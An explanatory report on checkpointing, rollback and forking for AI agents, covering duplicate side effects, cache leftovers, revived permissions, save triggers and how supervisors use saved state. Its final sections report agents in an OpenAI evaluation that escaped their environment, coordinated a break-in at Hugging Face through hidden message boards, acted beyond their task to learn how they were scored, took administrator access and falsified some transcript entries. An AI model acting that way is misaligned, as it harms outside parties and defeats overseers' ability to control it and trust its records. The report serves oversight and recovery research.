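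Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in 2025 by running one prompt 1,000 times. According to a summary of its article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, standard server software produced 80 different answers. msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* adds that the model was a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and that the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. After the company rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

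*DiFR* (2025) points out that this holds only when the model, software and GPU type stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the server's scheduler and cache must also supply the same inputs, since a repeatable calculation still gives a different answer if its input has changed. Repeatability can also slow a server down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required it slowed the whole batch and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why developers mostly use repeatable inference for debugging and verification.

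An agent on a commercial service will therefore probably not repeat its actions exactly. Even if inference were repeatable, the agent might act differently because it also reads clocks, web pages and replies from other services. One changed timestamp in its context can lead to a different next step.

### Requests that run twice

Banks and other services often detect duplicates by a reference number that the sender attaches to each request. *ACRFence* shows how a restored agent can get past this check. An agent creates a reference number, transfers $500 and crashes. The framework restores it to a point before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank treats the two requests as separate and pays $1,000 in total.

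In a test that used Claude Code, the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs made a duplicate transfer, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The test was small and covered one model, but the same cause applies to any agent that writes a new reference for each attempt.

*ACRFence* also collects at least 45 reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls, from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks. None of the frameworks guarantees that a call takes effect exactly once. CrewAI users, for example, saw emails sent again, and users of the automation tool n8n saw repeated charges. Some of the problems don't involve checkpoints, such as when a tool in Claude Code ran a second time after the user had approved it. Restoring an agent therefore adds another cause of a problem that many frameworks already have.

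One remedy is for the harness to supply a reference derived from something stable, such as the invoice number. This works when the service checks references and the harness can tell which invoice a call concerns. *ACRFence* proposes a more general method, in which software outside the agent logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the new call means the same thing as a logged one, the software returns the old reply without running the call again. If the recipient or the amount has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a fork. The developers had not yet built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or an attacker could fool it.

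*Agent libOS* takes a more cautious approach. It records each external operation before sending it. If a crash prevents it from receiving the result, it marks the outcome as unknown and never repeats the operation automatically. In some cases it can request a receipt from the service. Otherwise the outcome remains unknown, and the work may have to wait for a person. This is slower, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgement of whether two requests are the same.

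### Leftovers in caches and memory

After a restore, the server can always recompute the KV cache from the context, but some applications keep one cache for a whole session and add to it at each step. If such an application deletes a rejected step from the conversation and continues with the same cache, the deleted text still influences the model's next reply, though a person reading the conversation can't see it.

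Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested how much a deleted step can still affect a model through its cache. In their main test, a model had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient after an earlier, rejected step had named a different recipient. They deleted that step and gave the model the same final instruction twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the conversation without it. The test covered seven open models and nine variants of the deleted step, for a total of 63 cases.

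The document went to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In every case, the old cache led to the same outcome as leaving the rejected text in the conversation, so deleting the text had not changed the outcome. When Zhang and Yang replaced only the wrong recipient's name with neutral words of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared, which rules out the length of the cache as the cause.

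Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each sent the document to the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, while three other models, including Phi-4, never did. Deleted text that merely stated a recipient caused 7 errors in 21 cases, compared with 10 in 21 for a direct command. LangGraph's own function for returning to an earlier point also left the old cache in place. The researchers designed the cases to expose the problem, so the total of 25 errors in 63 cases is not an estimate of how often it occurs in practice.

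The problem affects only sessions that keep their cache across the rollback. Server software such as vLLM can look up cached results by the exact text of each request, so it doesn't reuse results for deleted text. If a session does keep its cache, the application can rebuild it, cut it back to the right length or restore a saved copy, and each method removed every error in the tests. Shah and Kathrotia note that commercial services can hide the state of the cache, which may leave customers unable to check it. They suggest that the harness record this gap whenever it rolls an agent back.

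A mistake in long-term memory can also survive a restore. Suppose that by 10:30 another program has merged the database agent's note about closed accounts into a guide that several agents read. Removing the note leaves the mistake in the guide. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback has to follow a bad record into everything derived from it, including summaries, caches and other agents. A rollback can only repair the copies that somebody has found, so anyone who reports a successful one should say how far they searched.

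### Permissions that come back

A restore can revive permissions that a supervisor has withdrawn and approvals that the agent has already used. *ACRFence* gives the example of a manager who approves the deletion of one customer's data. The agent deletes the data and is then restored to the moment just after the approval, so its context contains an approval that looks unused. In the paper's test, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt. The problem also occurs in ordinary software. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, reported that a single-use token reappeared after a restore and that nobody could revoke it.

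*Agent libOS*, which drops revoked permissions when it forks a run from a checkpoint, also applies the limits of the task. The new run receives at most the permissions in all three of these sets:

$$A_{\text{fork}} \subseteq A_{\text{saved}} \cap A_{\text{current}} \cap A_{\text{task}}$$

Here *A*<sub>saved</sub> contains the permissions in the checkpoint, *A*<sub>current</sub> contains those the original agent holds now, and *A*<sub>task</sub> contains any limit the supervisor has set for the task. *Agent libOS* also removes expired permissions and those with a limited number of uses, and discards any action the model had requested but not yet carried out.

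This protects only permissions that *Agent libOS* enforces. If the agent had saved a database password in a file, a restore could bring the file back, and the password would work until someone changed it. To withdraw access permanently, a supervisor must therefore revoke it at the service that grants it.

### Checking a restore before it takes effect

Most of these remedies address only one kind of failure. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) look for a general test of whether a planned restore is safe. They apply the same test to forks and to merges, which combine separate runs into one.

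Their example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget (*r*), obtains approval (*a*), pays supplier L or supplier R (*p<sub>L</sub>* or *p<sub>R</sub>*) and orders the shipment (*s*). The school's rules allow two complete sequences, and the agent may stop partway through either:

$$r\,a\,p_L\,s \qquad \text{or} \qquad r\,a\,p_R\,s$$

Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint after *r*, obtains approval (*a*) and authorises the payment to R (*p<sub>R</sub>*). It then restores the checkpoint to compare R with L. The restored workspace shows only *r*, so the agent might ask for approval again or pay L as well. But the actual history is *r a p<sub>R</sub>*, and the rules allow only *s* after that.

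The method therefore relies on a record that the agent can't change, kept by a trusted program that handles all tool calls. Before a restore, fork or merge takes effect, this program does the following:

1. It uses the record to list every way in which the task could still finish within the rules.
2. It removes any way that could, at some point, make a result that the task still requires impossible to reach.
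3. If nothing remains, it refuses the request and returns a proof that no safe way exists. Otherwise, it allows exactly the ways that remain.

The second step catches conflicts that are easy to miss. Suppose a company has a normal procedure for releasing software, which requires approval before release, and an emergency procedure, in which a written report follows the release. Each is safe alone, but the program has to reject the combination if one workflow must keep both possible and they share the same release step. Releasing early would rule out the normal procedure, and banning early release would rule out the emergency one.

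The record of past calls must show which calls refer to the same action. Otherwise, even with a complete list of calls, the program can't determine whether a restored request to "approve purchase 42" should reuse the existing approval or needs a new one.

Zheng and colleagues checked central parts of their argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and ran 19 tests of the software. The guarantee holds only if someone writes down the task's rules and possible results in advance and every tool call passes through the trusted program. Purchasing procedures can meet these conditions, but an agent that writes and runs its own scripts may not. The database agent sent its emails through such a script. The method also controls only future actions, so it can't reverse a payment that has already gone out.

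### How few systems offer rollback

Ding and colleagues found 27 works with a rollback mechanism among 435, but these cover three different operations. Some systems restore a stored fact, some compensate for a half-finished task, and some undo an external effect such as a payment. They consider the last the most important and the rarest, so almost certainly fewer than 27 of the works can undo an external effect.

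They trace part of the shortage to what systems record when they act. To repair the consequences of a bad record, people need to know which actions relied on it, and a system that doesn't save these links at the time may be unable to reconstruct them. Common tests give developers little reason to save these links. AppWorld and τ-bench, two tests of agents that use tools, score whether an agent took the right action but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

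## Who can request a save, and what should trigger one?

The 10:00 checkpoint was useful because it was made before the bulk change at 10:20. That was luck, since the company's software saves on a fixed schedule. A save can also be triggered by a supervisor's command, a rule in the harness or a request from the agent. These triggers depend on different information, so each misses different mistakes.

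| Trigger | Information available | What it misses | Database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's command | Plans and events outside the agent's context | Anything that happens while nobody is watching | No save before 10:20, because nobody expected trouble |
| Fixed schedule | The time, or a count of steps or tokens | What the agent is about to do | A save at 10:00, 20 minutes early |
| Rule in the harness | The name and wording of each tool call | Effects that the wording doesn't reveal, and risks that nobody wrote into the rule | A save at 10:20 only if the rule covers bulk database changes |
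| Agent's request | The agent's plan and its doubts about it | Mistakes that the agent doesn't recognise | Probably no save, because the agent saw nothing wrong |

### The triggers in existing systems

A supervisor often knows things the agent doesn't. An administrator who plans to restructure the database at noon can save every agent's state at 11:55. But someone has to foresee the need. Wu and colleagues note that with E2B, for example, developers choose when to take a snapshot. Saving on command is also useful after a mistake. At 10:30, the employee should save the faulty state before restoring the 10:00 one, because the faulty one contains the agent's record of the bulk change and of the customers it emailed.

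Saving on a schedule doesn't require anyone to foresee when a save will be needed. UK AISI's Inspect can save at intervals of time or tokens, and by default it saves every 500,000 tokens. It waits for the end of a turn, so a slow command can delay a save. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, saves the files after every turn. Its harness doesn't allow background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running between turns and the checkpoint doesn't need to include memory. However, this also means the agent can't leave a server running while it works on something else.

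A rule in the harness can save the state immediately before a risky action, so that a restore discards as little good work as possible. But Nous Research's list of destructive commands for Hermes includes none for databases or email, so neither the bulk change nor the mailing would have triggered a save. Hermes also makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn. If the agent edits a folder's files for 20 minutes and then deletes the folder in the same turn, the only checkpoint from that turn predates the edits.

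Most Hermes users never roll back, but businesses may need to more often. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

Sprites is a sandbox service in which agents can manage their own checkpoints. Fly.io, a cloud company, launched it on 9 January 2026 (Willison, 2026). The documentation suggests that an agent save before a risky step and restore if the step fails, without any outside coordination. The agent can add a comment to its checkpoint to tell people why it saved. Sprites also saves automatically, but those checkpoints have no comments, and the service deletes older ones over time.

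An agent inside a sandbox may not be able to use its checkpoints when the sandbox fails. In *Sprites become unusable when agents checkpoint*, a thread on Fly.io's user forum, one user describes sandboxes that stopped responding. The user reports being unable to list or restore checkpoints and having to destroy the sandbox. This is one complaint about one product, but it supports keeping at least one way to restore checkpoints from outside the sandbox.

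### Who can call which function

Guo and colleagues compare Planarian with nine other systems by the functions they offer and the parties who can use them:

| System | Snapshot | Rollback | Fork | User | Harness | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenClaw | Partial | Partial | No | Yes | Partial | No |
| Podman, E2B, CubeSandbox, DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
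| SagaLLM | No | Partial | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| LogAct | No | Partial | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cordon | Partial | Partial | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planarian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table marks LangChain, the project behind LangGraph, "No" for all three functions because its checkpoints save the progress of the work but not the files and processes. The table lists functions and parties separately, so it doesn't show whether, for example, LogAct's agent can start every kind of recovery that LogAct supports. In Planarian, all three parties can call all three functions.

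An agent might still be able to use a system marked "No" in the last column. For example, a developer could offer E2B's snapshot function to an agent as a tool. Guo and colleagues argue that choosing which checkpoint to restore is harder, because the agent needs to know what each checkpoint contains and how it relates to the progress of the task. The notes in Planarian's checkpoints provide this information.

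Supervisors also have reason to treat the functions differently. A snapshot only adds a copy, but a rollback discards work and could undo a supervisor's correction, and a fork starts another running agent. A company could let its agent take snapshots freely but require a person's approval for rollbacks and forks.

### How often should a schedule save?

Saving often takes time, but a crash destroys more work when saves are further apart. In 1974 John W. Young published a formula for the interval that balances the two. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter derivation with the same result.

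Let *C* be the time a save takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction *C/T* of the running time. A crash comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work, so crashes waste a fraction *T*/2*M*. The total waste is approximately

$$W(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}.$$

As *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains, the waste is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

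$$T = \sqrt{2CM}.$$

If a save takes 5 seconds and the system fails every 2 hours on average, then

$$T = \sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 7200} \approx 268 \text{ seconds},$$

or about four and a half minutes. Saving and lost work then each waste about 1.9% of the time. If the system saved every minute, the total would be 8.8%, almost all of it spent on saving. If it saved every half hour, the total would be 12.8%, almost all of it lost work.

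Faster saves shorten the best interval between saves. With DeltaBox's save time of about 11 milliseconds, the same formula gives roughly 12 seconds, which helps explain why a system with fast saves can save after every step. Restore time matters much less. Saxena and colleagues also derive a version of the formula that maximises the share of time a system is available, and with a 10-second restore it gives 274 seconds instead of 268.

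The formula is a rough guide even for crashes. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) notes that it requires the time between failures to be long compared with the time a save takes, and assumes that both the save time and the failure rate are constant. A particular system's failure rate may also be hard to estimate.

### Why harmful decisions don't fit the formula

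A crash is obvious immediately, so the latest checkpoint is normally valid. Engineers who run large scientific computations also deal with silent errors, in which faulty hardware corrupts some data but the program keeps running. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) explains that people often can't tell when such an error happened, so they don't know which checkpoint, if any, is still valid.

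A harmful decision by an agent resembles a silent error. Suppose the company had saved a checkpoint every 268 seconds from 10:00. By 10:30, its three latest checkpoints would have been from 10:17:52, before the bulk change, and from 10:22:20 and 10:26:48, after it. Restoring the latest would have brought the mistake back. The employee would have had to work out when the agent went wrong, then skip the last two checkpoints and restore the one from 10:17:52.

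Researchers differ on how late detection affects the best interval. Saxena and colleagues find that the formula holds when the detection delay is much shorter than the interval, and that if the delay is very long, the interval should be at least as long as the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* finds that the formula is a good approximation if the delay is short compared with the time between errors. In the example, the ten-minute delay is more than twice the interval but only a twelfth of the two hours between failures.

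The best interval between saves probably depends on how many old checkpoints the system keeps. A short interval does no harm if the system keeps them all, because people can return to a checkpoint from before a mistake, but if it keeps only the latest, a short interval almost guarantees that no clean copy remains. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. Twenty checkpoints saved 268 seconds apart would cover about an hour and a half, so a mistake discovered the next morning would be in all of them. LangGraph, Cline and E2B have no default limit, according to Wu and colleagues. A supervisor with limited storage could keep every recent checkpoint and a few older ones, such as one per day.

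Another remedy is to check the state before saving it. The 2015 work on silent errors recommends combining checkpoints with verification. For the database agent, a program could compare the number of closed accounts with the previous count and mark the checkpoint as suspect if the number has jumped suddenly. Such checks catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

The formula also measures damage in lost working time. But the agent could email 4,000 customers within seconds, and the harm would be the same however recent the last checkpoint was. Harmful decisions are also more likely at some steps than at others, so it might be better to choose when to save than to save at fixed intervals.

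### RippleCP: how much does the timing matter?

*RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured how much time a checkpoint saves after a crash, depending on when the harness takes it. Codex with GPT-5.4 worked once through each of 12 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. Each run had three or four steps, and a step could contain many tool calls.

They then picked an early and a late point in each run and compared what happened when the harness saved a checkpoint at that point with what happened when it didn't. In both cases, the run crashed at the same later step, and the agent recovered from its latest checkpoint, or from the beginning if it had none. The model, tools and stopping rule were the same in both. The researchers counted the recovery time plus the time needed to make the checkpoint. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, they repeated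 each comparison two or three times in random order, for a total of 53 matched pairs.

The main results cover the ten tasks in which the recovered agent produced a correct repair:

| Comparison | With the checkpoint | Without it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, compared with none | 100.8 s | 200.8 s | 100.0 s |
| Second checkpoint one step later, compared with only the earlier one | 100.6 s | 99.5 s | −1.1 s |

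The first checkpoint provided nearly all of the benefit, with a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 131 seconds. The interval for the second was −9.5 to 8.4 seconds, which is consistent with no benefit. Making a checkpoint took about 4.4 seconds. Akewar and Ranjan recommend making one at the first safe point and ranking later points only if the task is known to have several time-consuming steps.

The second checkpoint preserved 41.8 seconds of completed work. Under Young's formula, this should have saved the same amount of time later, but the measured saving was zero or close to it. A conventional program repeats its lost steps at the same speed, but a recovering agent looks at the files it has and works out again what to do, which may take about as long from either checkpoint.

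Timing was unimportant in these tasks because about 74% of the original work fell in the first step, so later checkpoints could protect little additional work. The first checkpoint was also always the earliest one, so the test can't separate the value of saving early from the value of having any checkpoint. Only the three four-step tasks allowed a direct comparison between two later points. The earlier point was better in all three, by an average of 8.6 seconds. If a supervisor had known that the crash would come late, the later checkpoint would have been the better choice in 5 of the 12 tasks.

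In the study, the agent rated the importance of each step, although nobody had asked it to judge where a checkpoint would help. Among the first checkpoints, those at steps the agent rated as more important tended to save less time, with a rank correlation of −0.58. The number of tool calls was a much better guide to the time saved, with a correlation of +0.85. With ten cases, the negative correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it does not support using an agent's sense of importance to decide when to save.

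Letting the agent choose when to save therefore seems to add little to crash recovery when the harness already saves automatically. This may not hold for harmful decisions, because Akewar and Ranjan stopped the agent at chosen points and left out corrupted decisions and irreversible side effects. Any intact checkpoint will do after a crash, but recovering from a harmful decision requires one saved before it. If the database agent had saved at 10:19, the company could have kept the 19 minutes of good work that are lost by restoring to 10:00.

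To prevent the emails, however, the agent would have had to wait while somebody looked at its plan.

### What an agent's request could add

An agent may be able to identify a risky step before anyone else. The harness can check a command to close customer accounts only once the model produces it, but the model's reasoning may show several steps earlier that it isn't sure whether customers without a recent order count as closed. The agent may also recognize that it is confused, for instance because two tools report different customer numbers. A rule that examines only commands can't detect either problem.

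There is less evidence that agents can use this advantage. *AgentRewind* took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, told the agent about the failures and asked it to try another approach. Agents that could go back to an earlier checkpoint completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that had to continue from where they were. This suggests that agents can often choose a useful point to return to once an outside program has told them they are stuck. In the game tests by Guo and colleagues, the model considered going back only after a round had ended. Both experiments saved automatically, so neither tested whether an agent can tell in advance when a save is needed.

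Existing systems already supply some parts of a procedure for agent-triggered saves. For the database agent, it could work like this:

1. At 10:19 the agent calls a save tool and gives a reason: it is about to close 4,000 accounts and isn't sure that the rule for inactive customers is right. Inspect accepts save requests from agents, and Sprites lets them add a comment.
2. The harness captures the state between commands, as Planarian does. If the save fails, it blocks the risky step, whereas Hermes would go ahead.
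3. The harness notifies the supervisor. It passes on the agent's reason and adds facts that it has established itself, such as the exact command and the number of records affected, because the agent's description may be wrong.
4. The agent pauses or continues, according to a rule that the supervisor set beforehand.
5. The supervisor lets the agent resume, restores an earlier checkpoint or stops the agent and keeps the saved state for examination.

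The fourth step determines how much protection the request gives. If the next action stays inside the recovery boundary, such as rewriting a local file, the agent can usually continue, because a restore would undo any damage. If the action has an external effect, the agent should wait. The supervisor also needs to decide what happens when nobody replies. If the harness had let the agent proceed after ten minutes without a reply, the agent would have sent the emails at about 10:30.

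If the harness already saves after every step, an agent's request for a save can mark the latest checkpoint, protect it from routine deletion and record the agent's reason, without creating a new copy. The automatic saves are still necessary, because an agent that is the source of the danger might not ask for one.

### Delay, storage and alarm fatigue

Some of the overhead of saving is easy to estimate. The original runs in *RippleCP* lasted just under four minutes on average and contained about 29 recorded actions, and a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds and 14 MB. Saving after every action would have added over two minutes and about 400 MB per task. Incremental saves like DeltaBox's would cut the delay to a fraction of a second.

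Waiting for a person's approval takes far longer than a short save. A harness can finish a short save while the model is responding, but a 20-minute wait for approval delays the agent. The outside world keeps changing during that wait, so the agent may have to recheck its information before it continues.

Supervisors' attention is also limited. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each asks for a review six times a day. At two minutes per request, the 300 reviews would take ten hours. If only three of them reveal a real problem, supervisors will probably start approving requests without reading them closely. This effect, known as alarm fatigue, makes the important requests easier to miss.

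False alarms can also harm the work. One version of the agent in *AgentRewind* had a second model that reviewed every tool call and rejected those it judged unsafe. With GPT-5.4, this agent did markedly worse than one without a reviewer, and with GPT-5.4 mini it did about as well. Rejecting a harmless action can derail a task, whereas an unnecessary save takes a few seconds at most. The harness can therefore grant save requests freely and reserve notices and pauses for actions that a restore could not undo.

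### A precedent: Claude's ability to end conversations

Anthropic has already given two of its models a different kind of trigger. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), it let them end conversations in its consumer chat products when users were persistently harmful or abusive. Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of its exploratory work on possible AI welfare, but said it was also relevant to alignment and safeguards.

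The Decoder reported that Anthropic let Claude end a conversation only as a last resort or when the user asked it to. AiNews' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* adds that Claude did not do so when a user showed signs of self-harm or was in a crisis. An agent's right to pause would need similar exceptions. If the database agent paused halfway through moving customer records to a new server, customers might be unable to log in until somebody replied. The harness should let the agent finish or undo the move before pausing.

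The effects were also easy to reverse. A user couldn't continue the ended conversation but could edit an earlier message and carry on from there, which amounts to a fork from an earlier point in the text. Anthropic could let the model act without asking anyone because a wrong decision caused the user so little trouble. A save request also causes little trouble, as long as the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer.

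The comparison is limited because Claude's trigger was the user's behaviour, while an agent would often have to doubt its own behaviour to request a save. A model may also not use its trigger when people expect it to. The Decoder's reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but Claude kept chatting.

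## What can human supervisors do with a saved state?

A checkpoint lets the company stop the database agent without losing its work, examine its state before letting it continue, rerun it from before the mistake to find the cause, and keep the state as evidence. All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem and having time to investigate.

### Stopping earlier

Stopping an agent wastes more work if it has to start again from the beginning. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* compares restarting with resuming from a checkpoint in 18 scripted tasks, each with a failure at step 2, 4 or 8. Agents that restarted wasted 2, 4 or 8 actions, depending on where the failure came, while agents that resumed always wasted just one. The software saved after every successful step, and the test counted actions, not time or money.

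A supervisor who suspects a problem has to weigh the cost of a needless stop against the harm of letting the agent continue. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is causing harm, *C* the cost of stopping an agent that is doing nothing wrong, and *H* the harm that a stop would prevent. On average, stopping is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

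Suppose a stop would force the database agent to repeat four hours of work, while a real mistake would take 40 hours to repair. The employee should then stop the agent if the chance of a mistake is above 4/44, or about 9%. If a checkpoint reduces the time lost to a needless stop to ten minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, so even a weak suspicion is enough to justify stopping the agent.

Real supervisors may not behave this way. Researchers could test this by giving some people an agent with checkpoints and others an agent without them, then comparing how soon each group stops the agent.

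A recent incident suggests that people sometimes leave an AI system running for reasons other than fear of losing work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit security flaws got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to a run of the same evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. The staff more likely underestimated the problem than worried about losing work, since an evaluation is easy to repeat. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

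OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because they must stop the agents even when they are still unsure, this will cause some needless stops, and checkpoints would make these less disruptive.

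### Deciding whether to resume

A successful restore shows only that an agent can continue from a checkpoint. *Recoverability as a System Primitive* treats whether it should continue as a separate decision, and gives the example of an agent that edits a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version, and the later checkpoint B contains an edit that failed a check. If the agent crashes, software that always restores the newest checkpoint will restore B. Restoring A is better, as long as its approval still applies.

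The system also has to decide what the agent may do next, such as retry the failed step or make a new plan. It may continue only with a checkpoint *b* and an action *r* that belong to this set:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(b, r) : \text{current evidence supports } b \text{ and the rules allow } r \text{ from } b\}$$

If the set is empty, the system has to stop or ask a person. The database agent's 10:00 checkpoint may be sound, but retrying the job from there could send another 4,000 emails. The employee might let the agent resume only after switching off its email and giving it a precise definition of a closed account.

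*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* tests the choice of which checkpoint to restore in four scripted cases where the rules excluded the newest one. A program that followed the rules chose correctly in all four cases, while one that always restored the newest checkpoint chose wrongly each time. Both programs restored their chosen checkpoint exactly and finished with a correct result.

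In 20 further cases, a language model made a faulty version of a short document by leaving out something essential, such as a heading or a number. The first program always restored the faulty version, and the second always restored the approved one. A model then repaired the restored files, and all 40 passed the final check. Anyone who checked only the accuracy of the restore or the finished file would have found nothing wrong with either program.

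The version the agent starts from can matter even if the agent then fixes the error that the check found. These repairs were easy because the check looked for an exact piece of text that the model had been told to include. In ordinary work, a rejected version may contain a second error that no check covers, and restoring that version brings back both errors.

Another test varied the conditions at the moment of failure. The system had to continue in 12 runs and stop in another 24, where either the evidence for the checkpoint had expired or nobody knew whether an earlier action had taken effect. It decided correctly in all 36 runs. However, the researchers had written the rules and supplied the facts, so this shows only that the software followed its instructions. They did not test whether human reviewers would make the right decision.

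In one test, a program tampered with the rules so that the system carried out a forbidden action. The checking software accepted the run when it took its copy of the rules from that program, but rejected it when it used a copy made beforehand. Even then, the action had already taken effect. A supervisor should therefore keep a separate copy of the rules.

A few days before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to decide whether to resume its cyber evaluations. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied them with software packages. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and withdrew the agents' access. After several fixes, OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents had been using the server as a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or see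 why it mattered. On 8 July, agents set up a new board, which they later used to coordinate the attack. The storage preserved on 5 July presumably contained many of the earlier messages, so OpenAI may have had the evidence it needed before it resumed the evaluations.

### Running the agent again from before the mistake

A log records what an agent did but often leaves the cause unclear. Suppose the database agent read a vague instruction about inactive customers and an outdated list of closed accounts shortly before the bulk change. To find out whether the list led to the mistake, investigators can fork the agent from the last checkpoint before it read the list, remove the list from one fork and keep everything else the same. They should use a copy of the database and a dummy mail server, because the forks might otherwise repeat the harm.

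*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for such experiments. It works with teams of agents that exchange messages, and it saves each agent's state before every message. A user can go back to any message, edit it and let the team continue from there, while the tool keeps the original run. The checkpoints are approximate. For a web-browsing agent, for instance, AGDebugger saves the page's address and scroll position, but not the programs running in the page.

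Fourteen people at Microsoft who had experience with language models took part in a test of AGDebugger. In the first part, six of them looked for errors in two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. Each person used AGDebugger for one run and a version without the reset function for the other. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten of them reading before their first edit.

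In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to edit a failed run until it produced the right answer. They rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5 on average, but only two got the right answer, and both had edited an early message. Edits to later messages often had no obvious effect, possibly because the agents still had all the earlier messages in their context.

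The study was small and used only two tasks, so it is weak evidence about how much resets help people find causes. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because agents can act differently each time they run from the same checkpoint.

Investigators therefore need many replays. Suppose the database agent closes the accounts in 60% of replays from the same checkpoint. If investigators remove the outdated list and run a single replay, there is a 40% chance that the agent leaves the accounts alone even if the list had no influence. Now suppose they run ten replays of each version, and the agent closes the accounts in six with the list and in one without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about

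$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10}} \approx 0.18.$$

This gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 14 to 86 points, so the list probably mattered, but how much is unclear. If the rates were 60% and 50%, investigators would need about 190 replays of each version before the interval excluded zero. Rare acts are even harder to study. If an agent does something in 1% of runs, investigators need about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

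*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a replay method that needs far fewer resources. The researchers collected runs in which agents acted on something that their own context contradicted. In one, an agent tried to open a chat with a colleague named Mark, failed to notice that its chat with Mike was still open, and sent Mark's password to Mike. For each case, the researchers saved the input from the step just before the likely error, including the task, the history and what the agent could see on the screen. They then gave this input to a model and asked for the next action.

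Because each snapshot is only text, researchers can give the same moment to many models without rebuilding the chat program or website. They can also change one condition at a time. For example, Zhang and colleagues in some cases had a model replace a coworker's question with a different one and leave the rest of the snapshot unchanged.

The method shows only the next action, so it can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake a step later. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades in only about 76% of a 160-case sample. The main tests set the temperature to zero to make the answers easier to reproduce. Investigators of a real incident should use the agent's original settings, since they want to know how often the agent would have made the same choice.

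### Evidence from the Hugging Face incident

Preserved files helped OpenAI discover that its agents were involved in a break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same account, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

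The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an AI research nonprofit. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

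They established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their answers, a motive that would have been hard to infer from a list of commands alone. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Other questions were harder to answer:

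| Question | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|
| When did each action happen? | The transcripts had no times for single actions, so METR reconstructed approximate ones |
| Were the transcripts accurate? | Agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of them. These were small tests, and METR found no larger falsification |
| Had agents altered the message board? | METR saw no successful attempt, but OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access |
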